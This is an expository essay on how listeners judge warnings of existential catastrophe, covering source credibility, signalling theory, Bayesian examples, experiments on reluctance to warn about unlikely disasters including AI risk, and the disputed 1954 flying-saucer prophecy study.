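# Who is believed when they warn of catastrophe: status, signalling and motive in attitudes to existential-risk claims

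## How listeners judge a warning by its source

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, philosophers, campaigners and heads of companies have warned the public of such risks, first from nuclear war and more recently from artificial intelligence. Few listeners can check these warnings, so they consider whether the speaker knows the subject, is sincere, and stands to gain from the warning. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied how people make such judgments.

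### Why these warnings are hard to check

Under the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a risk is existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The word "permanently" excludes much that most people would call a catastrophe. Bostrom counted a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Philosophers still argue over the details. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should depend on lost potential or lost expected value, and what kind of probability it should use.

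On any of these definitions, the event has never happened in human history, as Bostrom put it in an interview with the journal Global Policy. Listeners therefore can't check a warner's record as they could a weather forecaster's, by comparing the forecasts with the days it rained. A catastrophe might leave nobody alive to confirm that the warning was right. If none comes, the warner may have been wrong, or may have been right about a danger that people averted or escaped by luck.

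Listeners with the right training can examine the argument behind a warning, but most lack that training. The literature review *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* describes how they can ask "Whom do I believe?" instead of "What is true?" It presents this as sensible, as long as the listener watches for signs that the source is deceptive or ignorant.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

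Aristotle thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. In the 1950s psychologists at Yale cut the list to expertise and trustworthiness, according to *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, and most later research on source credibility builds on that pair. Expertise is the ability to get the answer right, and trustworthiness is the intention to report it accurately. A speaker can have only one of these, like a sincere crank who lacks expertise or a well-informed lobbyist who is willing to mislead.

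An early Yale experiment measured how much the source matters when the words stay the same. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students a booklet of four short articles and varied the source named at the end of each. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy. The net share of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. Over all four topics, the net share was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, although the students learned the facts equally well from both.

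Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, apparently because readers remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. The main analysis covered only 61 students. The experiment also had no neutral source for comparison, so it can't show whether trusted sources increased agreement or distrusted ones reduced it. Oddly, on the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist persuaded slightly more readers than *Fortune* did.

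An audience's trust in a speaker depends heavily on what it believes, rightly or wrongly, the speaker wants. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, treat a biased speaker as someone whose claims follow the interests of a side instead of the facts. A sincere speaker can be biased in this sense because of one-sided information or poor reasoning. Their model implies that a claim counts for more when it goes against the speaker's known leaning. In their first study, 145 British participants judged how far a fictional character should change her mind about a government policy after hearing what a given source had said about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers were all within about 0.10 of the model's predictions. But the participants were judging what someone else should believe about an invented country, which is less emotionally charged than listening to an opponent.

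People do not always discount a claim when they are told that the speaker has a motive for making it. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, showed three groups of about a hundred people each short news items in which a scientist made a claim and a critic disputed it. All three groups trusted the scientist more when the critic worked outside the relevant field. The critic's vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills, made a difference mainly to the student group. The claims were bland (one concerned how high swifts fly by moonlight), and readers may look harder for motives when the subject is existential risk.

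The claim itself also affects how people see the speaker. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people trust a source less after hearing it say something unexpected, such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. A warning of extinction sounds unlikely to most listeners, so giving one takes away some of the credibility the speaker needs to be believed.

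### Signals and what makes them informative

A signal is an act or statement from which others infer something they cannot see directly, such as sincerity or skill. The economist Michael Spence developed the modern theory for hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, so they must judge by visible traits. Spence called the traits an applicant cannot control, such as age, "indices". He used "signal" only for traits the applicant can change by spending time, effort or money. His main example was education.

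Suppose half the applicants for a job would produce 1 unit of value and half would produce 2. Schooling does not raise productivity in this example, but *y* units of it cost the less able group *y* and the abler group only *y*/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. A less able applicant who gets *y\** units ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than the 1 available without schooling if *y\** is greater than 1. An abler applicant ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is less than 2. So if the employer sets *y\** between 1 and 2, only the abler group gets the schooling, and experience confirms the employer's belief that schooled applicants are better. If schooling cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer could not use it to tell them apart.

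Biologists met a similar problem in the peacock. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that showy ornaments are reliable signs of a male's quality because a poor specimen could not carry the burden. He extended this idea, which became known as the handicap principle, to signals in general. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists should drop it. On their account, later models show that a burden on the honest signaller is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, which depends instead on how honest and dishonest signallers differ in what they lose or gain by signalling. The peacock is also a poor example of the principle. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* cites measurements in which males with longer trains took off faster than males with shorter ones.

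Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two ideas against each other in a laboratory game with 196 students in Budapest. Senders had a hidden quality, high or low, and chose one of two meaningless symbols. Receivers then decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints, and did well only if they gave it to high-quality senders and withheld it from the rest. Making honest senders pay for the stronger symbol had no significant effect: signals were honest about 60% of the time when it cost them money, 57% when it was free and 59% when they earned money by using it. Making the symbol more expensive for dishonest senders did increase honesty, which reached 71% when switching to it cost a low-quality sender 1,500 forints and a high-quality sender only 200, compared with 49% when both symbols cost the same. Even at 71% honesty,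 receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time.

A costly signal is informative because an insincere person would lose more by sending it than they would gain. A visible sacrifice is not enough, because someone who gives up a large salary to warn of a catastrophe loses the same money whether or not they believe the warning. The sacrifice is informative if a pretender would gain nothing that made up for the loss, and much less so if fame or a better-paid job is waiting. Spence also pointed out that a signal can be informative about one ability and useless for another. Giving up the salary may be good evidence that the person is sincere but almost no evidence that they have the science right.

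Economists define cheap talk as a message that has no direct effect on anyone's pay-off. It can still carry information when the speaker and listener want similar things. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, which is a reason to take even an effortless warning seriously. But speakers may also want attention, money or influence, and those interests can conflict with the listener's.

### A worked example

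Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a warning should change a listener's mind. Before anyone speaks, the listener gives the hazard some probability of being real. The listener then compares how often this speaker would give the warning if the hazard were real with how often the same speaker would give it anyway:

P(real | warning) = P(warning | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(warning | real) × P(real) + P(warning | not real) × P(not real)]

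If 100 of 10,000 hypothetical hazards are real, a listener who knows nothing else should give each a 1% chance of being real. An honest expert who warns about 90% of the real hazards and 10% of the others gives 90 true warnings and 990 false ones, so a hazard this expert warns about has about an 8% chance of being real. A publicity-seeker warns about 90% of both kinds, so the chance stays at 1%. If warning required enough sacrifice from the speaker to cut the rate of false warnings to 2%, while the rate of true ones held at 90%, the chance would rise to about 31%.

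| Speaker | True warnings (100 real hazards) | False warnings (9,900 unreal hazards) | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Publicity-seeker | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |
| Speaker who pays a high cost to warn | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Even in the last row, the warning is more likely to be false than true. It may still justify action, since a 31% chance of losing everything is much worse than a 1% chance.

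The third row also depends on the strong assumptions that the cost reduces honest mistakes and doesn't suppress true warnings. A cost deters pretenders fairly directly, but it reduces honest mistakes only if it makes careful people wait until they are surer. If it also cut true warnings from 90% to 18%, the ratio of true to false rates would fall back to nine to one, a warning would again raise belief to only 8%, and most real hazards would go unannounced. Such silence is a real possibility, because there is evidence that people hold back warnings when a false alarm could embarrass them.

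Listeners rarely know which kind of speaker they are hearing. Suppose they think the speaker is equally likely to be the honest expert or the publicity-seeker. After the warning, their belief in the hazard rises only from 1% to 1.8%, while their belief that the speaker is the honest expert falls from 50% to 11%. The publicity-seeker warns all the time and the expert seldom does, so the warning is mostly evidence about the speaker. Collins and colleagues describe this pattern, which can arise without any hostility or bad reasoning on the listener's part.

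### Motive and argument

The publicity-seeker in the example takes belief back to 1%, where it stood before the warning. Finding out that a speaker had a motive to raise the alarm removes the support their word had given the claim. For belief to fall below 1%, the listener would have to think the speaker *more* likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Collins and colleagues call such a source "anti-reliable" and give the example of a used-car dealer who praises one car over another. Such people may exist, but wanting attention or money does not by itself make a speaker anti-reliable.

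The genetic fallacy is treating a claim as false because of where it came from. The *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the speaker's character, is closely related, and textbooks long listed it simply as an error. Many theorists now accept that facts about a source are often proper evidence. Roughly, these facts matter when judging testimony but not when judging an argument. "Trust me, this could kill everyone" is testimony, and its weight depends on who says it. A calculation of how much soot a burning city puts into the upper air is an argument, and it is sound or unsound no matter who does it or why. Most real warnings contain both. A reader may follow every step of a calculation and still have to take the input figures on trust, so it is fair to ask who chose them and why.

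Being sincere or having no financial interest does not make a warner's argument sound. Listeners also sometimes distrust speakers who have nothing obvious to gain, as people who present themselves as altruists have found.

### Status as an explanation

Status, the standing and deference a person has in the eyes of others, is probably the motive people most often attribute to those who predict disaster and to those who scoff at them. It is easy to use this explanation loosely. People can say that a scientist who speaks out wants attention, that one who keeps quiet is protecting her reputation, and that one who denies caring about either is deceiving herself. An explanation that fits every possible behaviour gives no reason to expect one over another. Penn and Számadó make a similar complaint about the handicap hypothesis, which they call incomplete until someone supplies a testable mechanism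 for how cost keeps signals honest.

Researchers can test the claim that someone warns of catastrophe for status if they specify whose esteem the person is supposed to want and measure that esteem separately from the warnings, for example through invitations, citations or ratings by colleagues. The status explanation should also predict something that sincere belief does not. A person who warns to gain standing among fellow scientists should warn more when those scientists are listening, and should soften or drop the warning when they begin to disapprove. Someone who believes the warning should be more willing to repeat it in private and to continue after it becomes embarrassing. The test is imperfect, because a believer may go quiet out of fear and a status-seeker may find a new audience. Evidence that warners gained status would not settle why they spoke, since a warning can raise someone's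 standing even if they gave it for another reason. Spence made a similar point about education, noting that a person who acquires it need not think of it as signalling.

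## Ten experiments on why people hold back warnings

Concern for status can keep people quiet as well as make them speak. A person who warns of an unlikely disaster will usually see nothing happen, and may then look like an alarmist who wasted everyone's money. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, that tested whether this prospect stops people from warning. The figures come from a working paper, and the CV of one of the four researchers (Lewis, 2025) listed no journal version.

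The same CV lists a $45,000 grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, is a large funder of work on AI risk. Its supporters often give such warnings themselves, so they have some reason to welcome evidence that people who give them are treated unfairly. But the team released its data, materials and preregistrations (analysis plans filed before the data came in), so sceptics can check the work.

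### Warning under one's own name

In the first study, 397 Americans recruited online imagined that they were experts on biological risk who believed there was a 5% chance that a new and extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions if it emerged, but if it never did, the money spent on the vaccine would be wasted. The researchers told half the participants that their warning would carry their name and the other half that it would be anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously.

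On a scale from 1 to 7, the average likelihood of warning was 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90 respectively. Both averages for warning are above the midpoint, so the typical participant leaned towards speaking up even under their own name, though less firmly. The result did not show whether the low probability affected the responses, since people might prefer anonymity for any unwelcome announcement.

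A second study, with 539 Americans, addressed that question. Some participants imagined a 1% chance of a storm that would kill 100 million people, and others a 99% chance of a storm that would kill one million. The expected deaths are almost equal, at 1,000,000 and 990,000. In both scenarios, participants planned to warn the public under their own names but could give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. On average, those who imagined the unlikely storm were more willing to pay for anonymity (3.67 versus 3.24) and more afraid of blame (4.39 versus 3.65).

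However, these storms differ in size as well as probability. Someone who talks about 100 million deaths may expect ridicule for the number, whatever probability they give it, and the design can't separate the two explanations. Existential risks are usually both improbable and enormous, so either explanation has much the same practical result for them.

The team then ran the storm study in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants, who were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they imagined. They also worried more about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that a more collectivist culture may explain this, but say the difference needs more research.

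### Politicians and AI researchers

Ordinary people rarely have a catastrophe to warn about, so the team also studied people who might, including 498 elected local policymakers in the United States. These policymakers imagined that they alone knew their municipality faced either a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They would warn the public through an article in the local newspaper, which they could sign or leave unsigned. On a five-point scale, where higher numbers apparently meant a stronger preference for signing, they averaged 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one. If that reading of the scale is right, they leaned towards signing in both cases and were only slightly more hesitant when the loss was unlikely.

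Another study asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government about AI over the next five years. One risk was unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate, and both were described as equally important to prepare for. Fear of criticism averaged 3.56 for the severe risk and 2.96 for the moderate one. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the same survey. Its invitation reached 9,407 researchers in May 2024, of whom 6.2% took part and 502 finished. The email gave no topic beyond AI, so it didn't especially attract people who were alarmed about AI, but with such a low response rate the respondents may still be unusual.

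Most of the ten studies share a weakness, as participants only imagined the situation. Their answers could not lose them a job or a friend, whereas real warners, such as an AI researcher who resigned in September 2026, can suffer real consequences. People may also misjudge how they would behave, so a participant who chooses "very likely to warn" on a screen might say nothing at a meeting with their head of department.

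Evidence about silence among real experts is hard to get. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) is a legal analysis of fears that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. It argues that physicists with private doubts probably feared that voicing them would hurt their careers. That is plausible, but the physicists' silence doesn't show it, since those with no doubts would have been just as quiet.

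The philosopher Huw Price describes a penalty that comes even earlier than the one in the experiments. New catastrophic risks are rare and hard to study, so anyone who raises one has to speculate. Price (2022) says in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that scientists who do so may meet disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Colleagues can disapprove on the day of the warning, without waiting to see what happens. An anonymous channel would protect scientists from this disapproval, but a promise to judge their forecasts fairly in ten years' time would not.

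### Blame after a false alarm

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Caviola and colleagues illustrate it with a bet on one roll of a die, which pays $10 if a four comes up and costs $1 otherwise. The bet loses five times out of six, but on average it gains about 83 cents, so a person who takes it and loses has still decided well. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* gives the proper standard, which is to consider only the information the decision-maker had, or failed to obtain, and how they used it. A warner who ignored evidence that was easy to find therefore deserves criticism even if the disaster happens.

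In another of the ten studies, participants thought a decision to warn was less justified when the disaster did not happen than when it did. Judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to assess past conduct fairly, made the same mistake. Similarly, in *Investigators are human too*, people who investigate hospital accidents assigned more responsibility to staff when the harm to the patient was worse, although they did not rate the worse incidents as more avoidable. So people who expect to be blamed unfairly for a warning seem to be right.

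### The arithmetic of false alarms

An outcome is still some evidence about the person who forecast it, and we can calculate how much. Suppose a forecaster warns of twenty independent hazards and correctly gives each a 5% chance. On average, nineteen will not happen. There is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none will, leaving the forecaster with twenty false alarms despite having made no mistakes.

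Suppose a listener starts out giving a 50% chance that the forecaster's probabilities are right and a 50% chance that these hazards never happen. Bayes' rule gives the listener's belief in the forecaster after a run of failed forecasts.

| Probability stated in each warning | Warnings, all of which came to nothing | Belief that the forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 49% |
| 5% | 20 | 26% |
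| 5% | 60 | 4% |
| 90% | 1 | 9% |

One failed warning should hardly affect a forecaster's reputation if it gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, but should badly damage it if it gave 90%. Listeners who judge a single 5% warning as harshly as a 90% one are making an error. After sixty failed warnings at 5%, though, they are right to grow doubtful, and the forecaster can't dismiss their doubts by pointing out that each warning was only for 5%.

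The calculation assumes that the hazards are independent, but those in warnings about a single technology often aren't. If someone uses the same argument to warn about each new AI model, a flaw in that argument undermines all the warnings, so twenty of them amount to much less than twenty separate tests. The calculation also assumes that nobody acts on the warnings, since a disaster that people prevent counts as a false alarm.

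### Who speaks first

A lone warner takes all the blame for a false alarm. Caviola and colleagues found that participants were much more likely to warn of an unlikely, large-scale risk if others had already done so. They were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence for the risk, such as an asteroid that anyone with a telescope could see, so nobody could later say the warner had imagined it.

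The team's computer simulation showed how one warning can then set off a cascade. In a simplified version, ten experts all privately think a hazard deserves a warning. The boldest will speak alone, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the boldest retires and the replacement will speak only after someone else has, nobody speaks, although the group's private opinion has barely changed. The number of public warnings can therefore be a poor guide to how many experts are worried.

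Differences of opinion among experts help to start a cascade of warnings, because someone who thinks the disaster very likely is less afraid of being wrong. But the first expert the audience hears from will tend to be the one with the highest estimate or the least concern for reputation, and the audience may take that person as typical of everyone who follows. A joint statement avoids this problem because nobody has to go first, which is one attraction of documents like the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

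A mathematical model in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) suggests that eminent experts may be reluctant to warn first, even though they seem to have standing to spare. In the model, an expert recommends a risky course only if its probability of success exceeds a cut-off, which rises with the expert's reputation. People act more vigorously on a famous expert's advice, which makes a failure more visible. The model also assumes that, at high reputation, a failure is stronger evidence of low ability than a success is of high ability. It deals with risky advice in general, but a warning about a 5% hazard carries the same risk, because the hazard usually won't occur and the warning will then look like a failure. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent computer scientists in AI, is an apparent exception. Caviola and colleagues credit his warnings with making it easier for others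 to speak.

### When listeners stop responding

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, points out on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people now use "crying wolf" for any alarm that turns out to be unnecessary, including honest ones, although the boy in the fable lied. She thinks this is a mistake. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, it is worth accepting up to ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one real attack. In general, a response that fully prevents a loss is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is greater than the burden of responding divided by the size of the loss. With Grace's numbers, any probability above 1% is enough.

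Woods (2022) makes a similar point in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, in which the boy states his probability each time. The villagers run out, find no wolf, and decide that he is an alarmist. On the third night they don't come, and the wolf eats them. Woods compares this with the scares over SARS and H1N1 influenza, which she thinks made people too ready to dismiss warnings of another pandemic before COVID-19. But three nights give the villagers almost no evidence about whether the boy's 5% is right. A boy who mistook every rustle for a wolf would have had the same record on the first two nights.

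The most serious objection to this argument came from a reader of Grace's post, who noticed that the person raising the alarm and the people answering it have different things at stake. Suppose that to the shepherd the flock is worth a hundred times the trouble of answering a false alarm, but to each neighbour it is worth only ten times. At a 5% chance of a wolf, the expected benefit of responding is five times the trouble for the shepherd, but only half the trouble for each neighbour. The neighbours should therefore stay in bed even if they fully believe the shepherd. Once this becomes a habit, they will also stay in bed when there is a wolf. A reader of Woods's parable compared such warnings to car alarms, which go off so easily that everyone ignores them.

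In this example, better evidence that the shepherd is honest would not change the neighbours' response. He would have to convince them that they have more to lose than they think, or make it easier for them to help, perhaps by asking two of them to look instead of the whole village. Human extinction would harm the neighbours as much as the shepherd, which weakens the objection if they accept that the warning is about extinction. The burden of prevention may still fall mostly on people who doubt the warning.

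In one case from weather forecasting, the conflict runs the other way. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* calculated the best warning rules for a typical forecaster and a typical user, given assumed losses for each. The user would want a red warning, the most serious kind, at the top three of eight forecast levels. The forecaster would never issue one, because severe weather is so hard to predict and the forecaster loses so much from false alarms. The public would then get too few warnings, as Caviola and colleagues fear. Whether a society gets too many warnings or too few depends on who bears the losses from a mistake, and for existential risks there are no agreed figures for either side's losses.

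Listeners may also stop responding to warnings without calculating anything. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, a warning may lose its effect when many safe experiences follow it, and this could be a key reason why accidents at work continue despite plentiful warnings, rules and protective equipment. Everyone has another safe experience with each year that passes without a nuclear war or an AI disaster.

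Grace's answer to the problem of credit is to collect many predictions from each person or movement and score them all. A single failed warning can't show that a forecaster exaggerates, but a large record can. If someone issues 400 independent warnings and gives each a 5% chance, about 20 should come true, and a forecaster with only four successes has almost certainly been exaggerating. One reader in the discussion worried that warners would avoid being proved wrong by never naming a date. Another replied that a forecaster who never says anything checkable gives listeners no reason to rate them highly.

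No one can have 400 scored warnings of extinction, so the record would have to come from smaller predictions. David Rode, a researcher quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), says that forecasters who want their big predictions believed must first show that they can make little ones. His colleague Paul Fischbeck wants regular forecasts of many climate variables, with the uncertainty stated, so that people can learn how accurate the forecasts are. A person who warns about AI could publish yearly forecasts of what the systems will be able to do. Accurate forecasts would be good evidence of the person's knowledge and care, but weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can be right about next year's AI systems and wrong about whether AI will ever escape human control.

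### Three possible remedies

Stating the probability has the best support. In one of the ten studies, when a predicted disaster didn't happen, people trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said how likely it was. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn similarly found that the public is more likely to trust and follow snow and ice warnings that include a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

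In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked 481 British residents about forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Readers took both to mean a chance of roughly 20%, but 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, against 22% for "a small possibility". In a later experiment with 802 people, a numerical range of 10–33% also suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did, although the wording made no difference to how concerned readers felt. A warner who wants to be modest would therefore probably do better to say "there is a 5% chance" than "it is unlikely".

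Experts sometimes have reasons to avoid numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a debate about the safety of an earlier American collider taught physicists to keep probabilities out of the argument over the Large Hadron Collider. They had found that the public could mistake an upper limit, such as "no more than one in a billion", for an estimate of the actual danger. Critics could also multiply any probability above zero by the loss of the whole world and conclude that the experiment wasn't worth it. CERN told its officials to say that the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. These physicists were reassuring people, but a warner who gives a 5% chance can also be misread, with some listeners hearing "it will happen" and others "it won't".

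Caviola and colleagues also propose that institutions regularly ask their experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones, with an estimate and a recommendation for each. An expert who answers a routine question has less reason to fear looking alarmist. Caviola and colleagues did not test this proposal. It might work better with graded responses agreed in advance, as in counter-terrorism, where officials can raise the alert by one level without treating every report as an emergency. Graded responses would also partly address the neighbours' complaint, since a 5% warning would burden them less than a 50% one.

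The virus study directly supports anonymous channels. They remove the rewards of warning as well as the penalties, so someone who only wants fame has no use for them. But they also make it harder for listeners to judge a source. An anonymous warner can't show sincerity by risking a career, and a competitor or a crank could send the same message. Caviola and colleagues suggest that the channel publish the warner's evidence, expertise and perhaps type of employer while keeping the name secret. An organisation would then have to check those credentials, and in a small field the published details might identify the person anyway. Participants in the virus study didn't have to worry about these problems, because the researchers had promised them that decision-makers would listen.

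## A flying-saucer group and its failed prophecy, 1954

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife from Oak Park, near Chicago, warned under her own name that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would collect her followers shortly before. The prediction came from her automatic writing, in which she believed that beings from other planets guided her hand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about it in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. Recent archival work has undermined much of their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which is the main source of the popular idea that doomsday believers grow more certain when events prove them wrong.

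### Why failure might strengthen belief

Festinger's theory concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Suppose a man has left his job because of a prophecy, and the predicted event doesn't happen. He could end the discomfort by giving up the belief, but then he would have to admit he left his job for nothing. So he looks for an explanation that saves the prophecy, and other believers help him accept it. The explanation is weak, so some discomfort remains. Winning converts reduces that discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. Festinger and his colleagues therefore predicted that a group would recruit harder after its prophecy failed than before.

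They expected this only under five conditions:

1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how they behave.
2. The believer has acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Those events happen, and the believer recognises them.
5. The believer has the support of other believers.

According to the psychologists, Martin's group behaved much as they had predicted. On the night of 20 December the believers removed the metal from their clothes and waited for a visitor who would lead them to a saucer, but nobody came. Shortly before five in the morning Martin wrote in a new message that the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers had turned away most reporters until then, but now they telephoned the newspapers themselves. On Christmas Eve they sang carols in front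 of about 200 spectators, thinking the saucers might still come.

The group broke up within weeks. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of committal to a mental hospital, and her most important followers, the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian, had to fight for custody of their children. Festinger and his colleagues blamed these legal troubles for the break-up and maintained that the leading members had kept their faith.

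### What the archives showed

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (*Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, 2025), Kelly compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time. The theory required a clear increase in recruiting after 21 December, but Kelly found that the group had already been recruiting for months. In April 1954 Martin wrote down several messages telling her to spread the news. In August Charles Laughead sent editors a warning about the flood, and the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings. The psychologists wrote that apparently no one had published the warning.

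The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists placed this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they used this to illustrate how hard the group was trying to win people over. One saucer had already failed to arrive by then, so they could call the second lecture a response to disappointment. Some of Kelly's examples of early recruiting are ambiguous in the same way because they come from those last few days, but the magazine articles and the messages from the spring are not.

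In 1955 Martin told the editor of *The Saucerian*, another UFO magazine, that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested to him that perhaps only their spirits had gone up. Kelly treats these remarks as a retreat from the prophecy, but they could also be an attempt to rescue it by giving it a spiritual meaning. Martin's later career is better evidence for Kelly's view. She went on channelling messages for decades as "Sister Thedra", and her later followers compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the flood prediction and no repetition of the message that called it off. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted the prophecy or that they continued to promote it.

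The observers' conduct is a more serious problem for the study. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. When no saucer came, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead gave a speech about how much he himself had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message that called off the flood. Laughead's speech and Martin's message, two of the most striking pieces of evidence for the theory, were therefore responses to one of the men who had proposed it.

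Another observer, Liz Williams, told the group about a dream she had made up, in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. Williams also faked messages from space, and she told a psychologist who came to check on the Laugheads' children to drop the matter.

Kelly accuses the three psychologists of knowing that their main claims were false. The notes are strong evidence of selective reporting, but it is harder to show what the men believed. Their published accounts also differ. In 1956 they described 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, and counted only eight as heavily committed. A year later Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who had believed completely.

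Not everyone agrees with Kelly about how far the damage goes. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas calls the focus on recruiting narrow and points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticized scholars for judging the whole study by whether believers recruited. Kelly replies that Festinger and his colleagues set the standard themselves. They did not expect the Millerites, who had awaited Christ's return in 1844, to give up Christianity when he failed to appear, so Kelly argues that continuing to believe in flying saucers shouldn't count as loyalty to Martin's prophecy. That seems right about the 1954 case, but Kelly's findings do not affect the laboratory experiments psychologists have also used to test cognitive dissonance.

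### Other prophecies that failed

Researchers who looked for the same pattern elsewhere mostly did not find it. Kelly cites a 1962 study by Hardyck and Braden of a Pentecostal group that did not turn to recruiting after its predicted apocalypse failed to happen. Kelly also cites two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions harmed recruitment.

*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) follows a small Baha'i sect in Montana whose leaders, Leland Jensen and later Neal Chase, made twenty dated predictions between 1979 and 1995. The first was for a nuclear war on 29 April 1980, and Balch and two students spent that night with members in their fallout shelters. After each failure the leaders sent out more press releases and called for more recruiting, as Festinger would have expected. Most ordinary members instead gradually learned to treat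 the predictions lightly and get on with their lives, while remaining loyal to Jensen. They also had less to lose from later failures, because the group had dismantled its shelters by the second prediction, in 1986.

Jensen and Chase gave seven kinds of explanation for their failed prophecies. They said that a prophecy had come true spiritually, or that some other event had fulfilled it, such as the eruption of Mount St Helens nineteen days after the first date. They also said that they had miscalculated, that they had made a prediction, not a prophecy, that they had a duty to warn people even when unsure, that God had granted a reprieve, and that the date had been a test of faith. In 1994 Chase claimed a "100 percent track record".

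Some of these explanations resemble reasonable ones. A scientist may also have a duty to warn of a danger that is far from certain, and people sometimes prevent a disaster after a warning. But before the first date, Jensen had written that a religion unable to predict the exact moment of the apocalypse lacked divine guidance, so he could not fairly blame human error afterwards. Someone who gave the danger a 5% chance at the start has a much better claim to that defence.

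Scholars disagree about how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that they usually do, because members come to believe that the predicted event happened invisibly. The Universal Link, a network of spiritual groups, expected a revelation visible to everyone, involving some kind of atomic activity, by Christmas 1967. When nothing happened, one member decided that people had taken the prophecy too literally, and a year later she saw ample evidence of an outpouring of cosmic energy. Melton says that believers in this way reinterpret a prophecy so that events can no longer refute it. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, also concludes that many groups survive.

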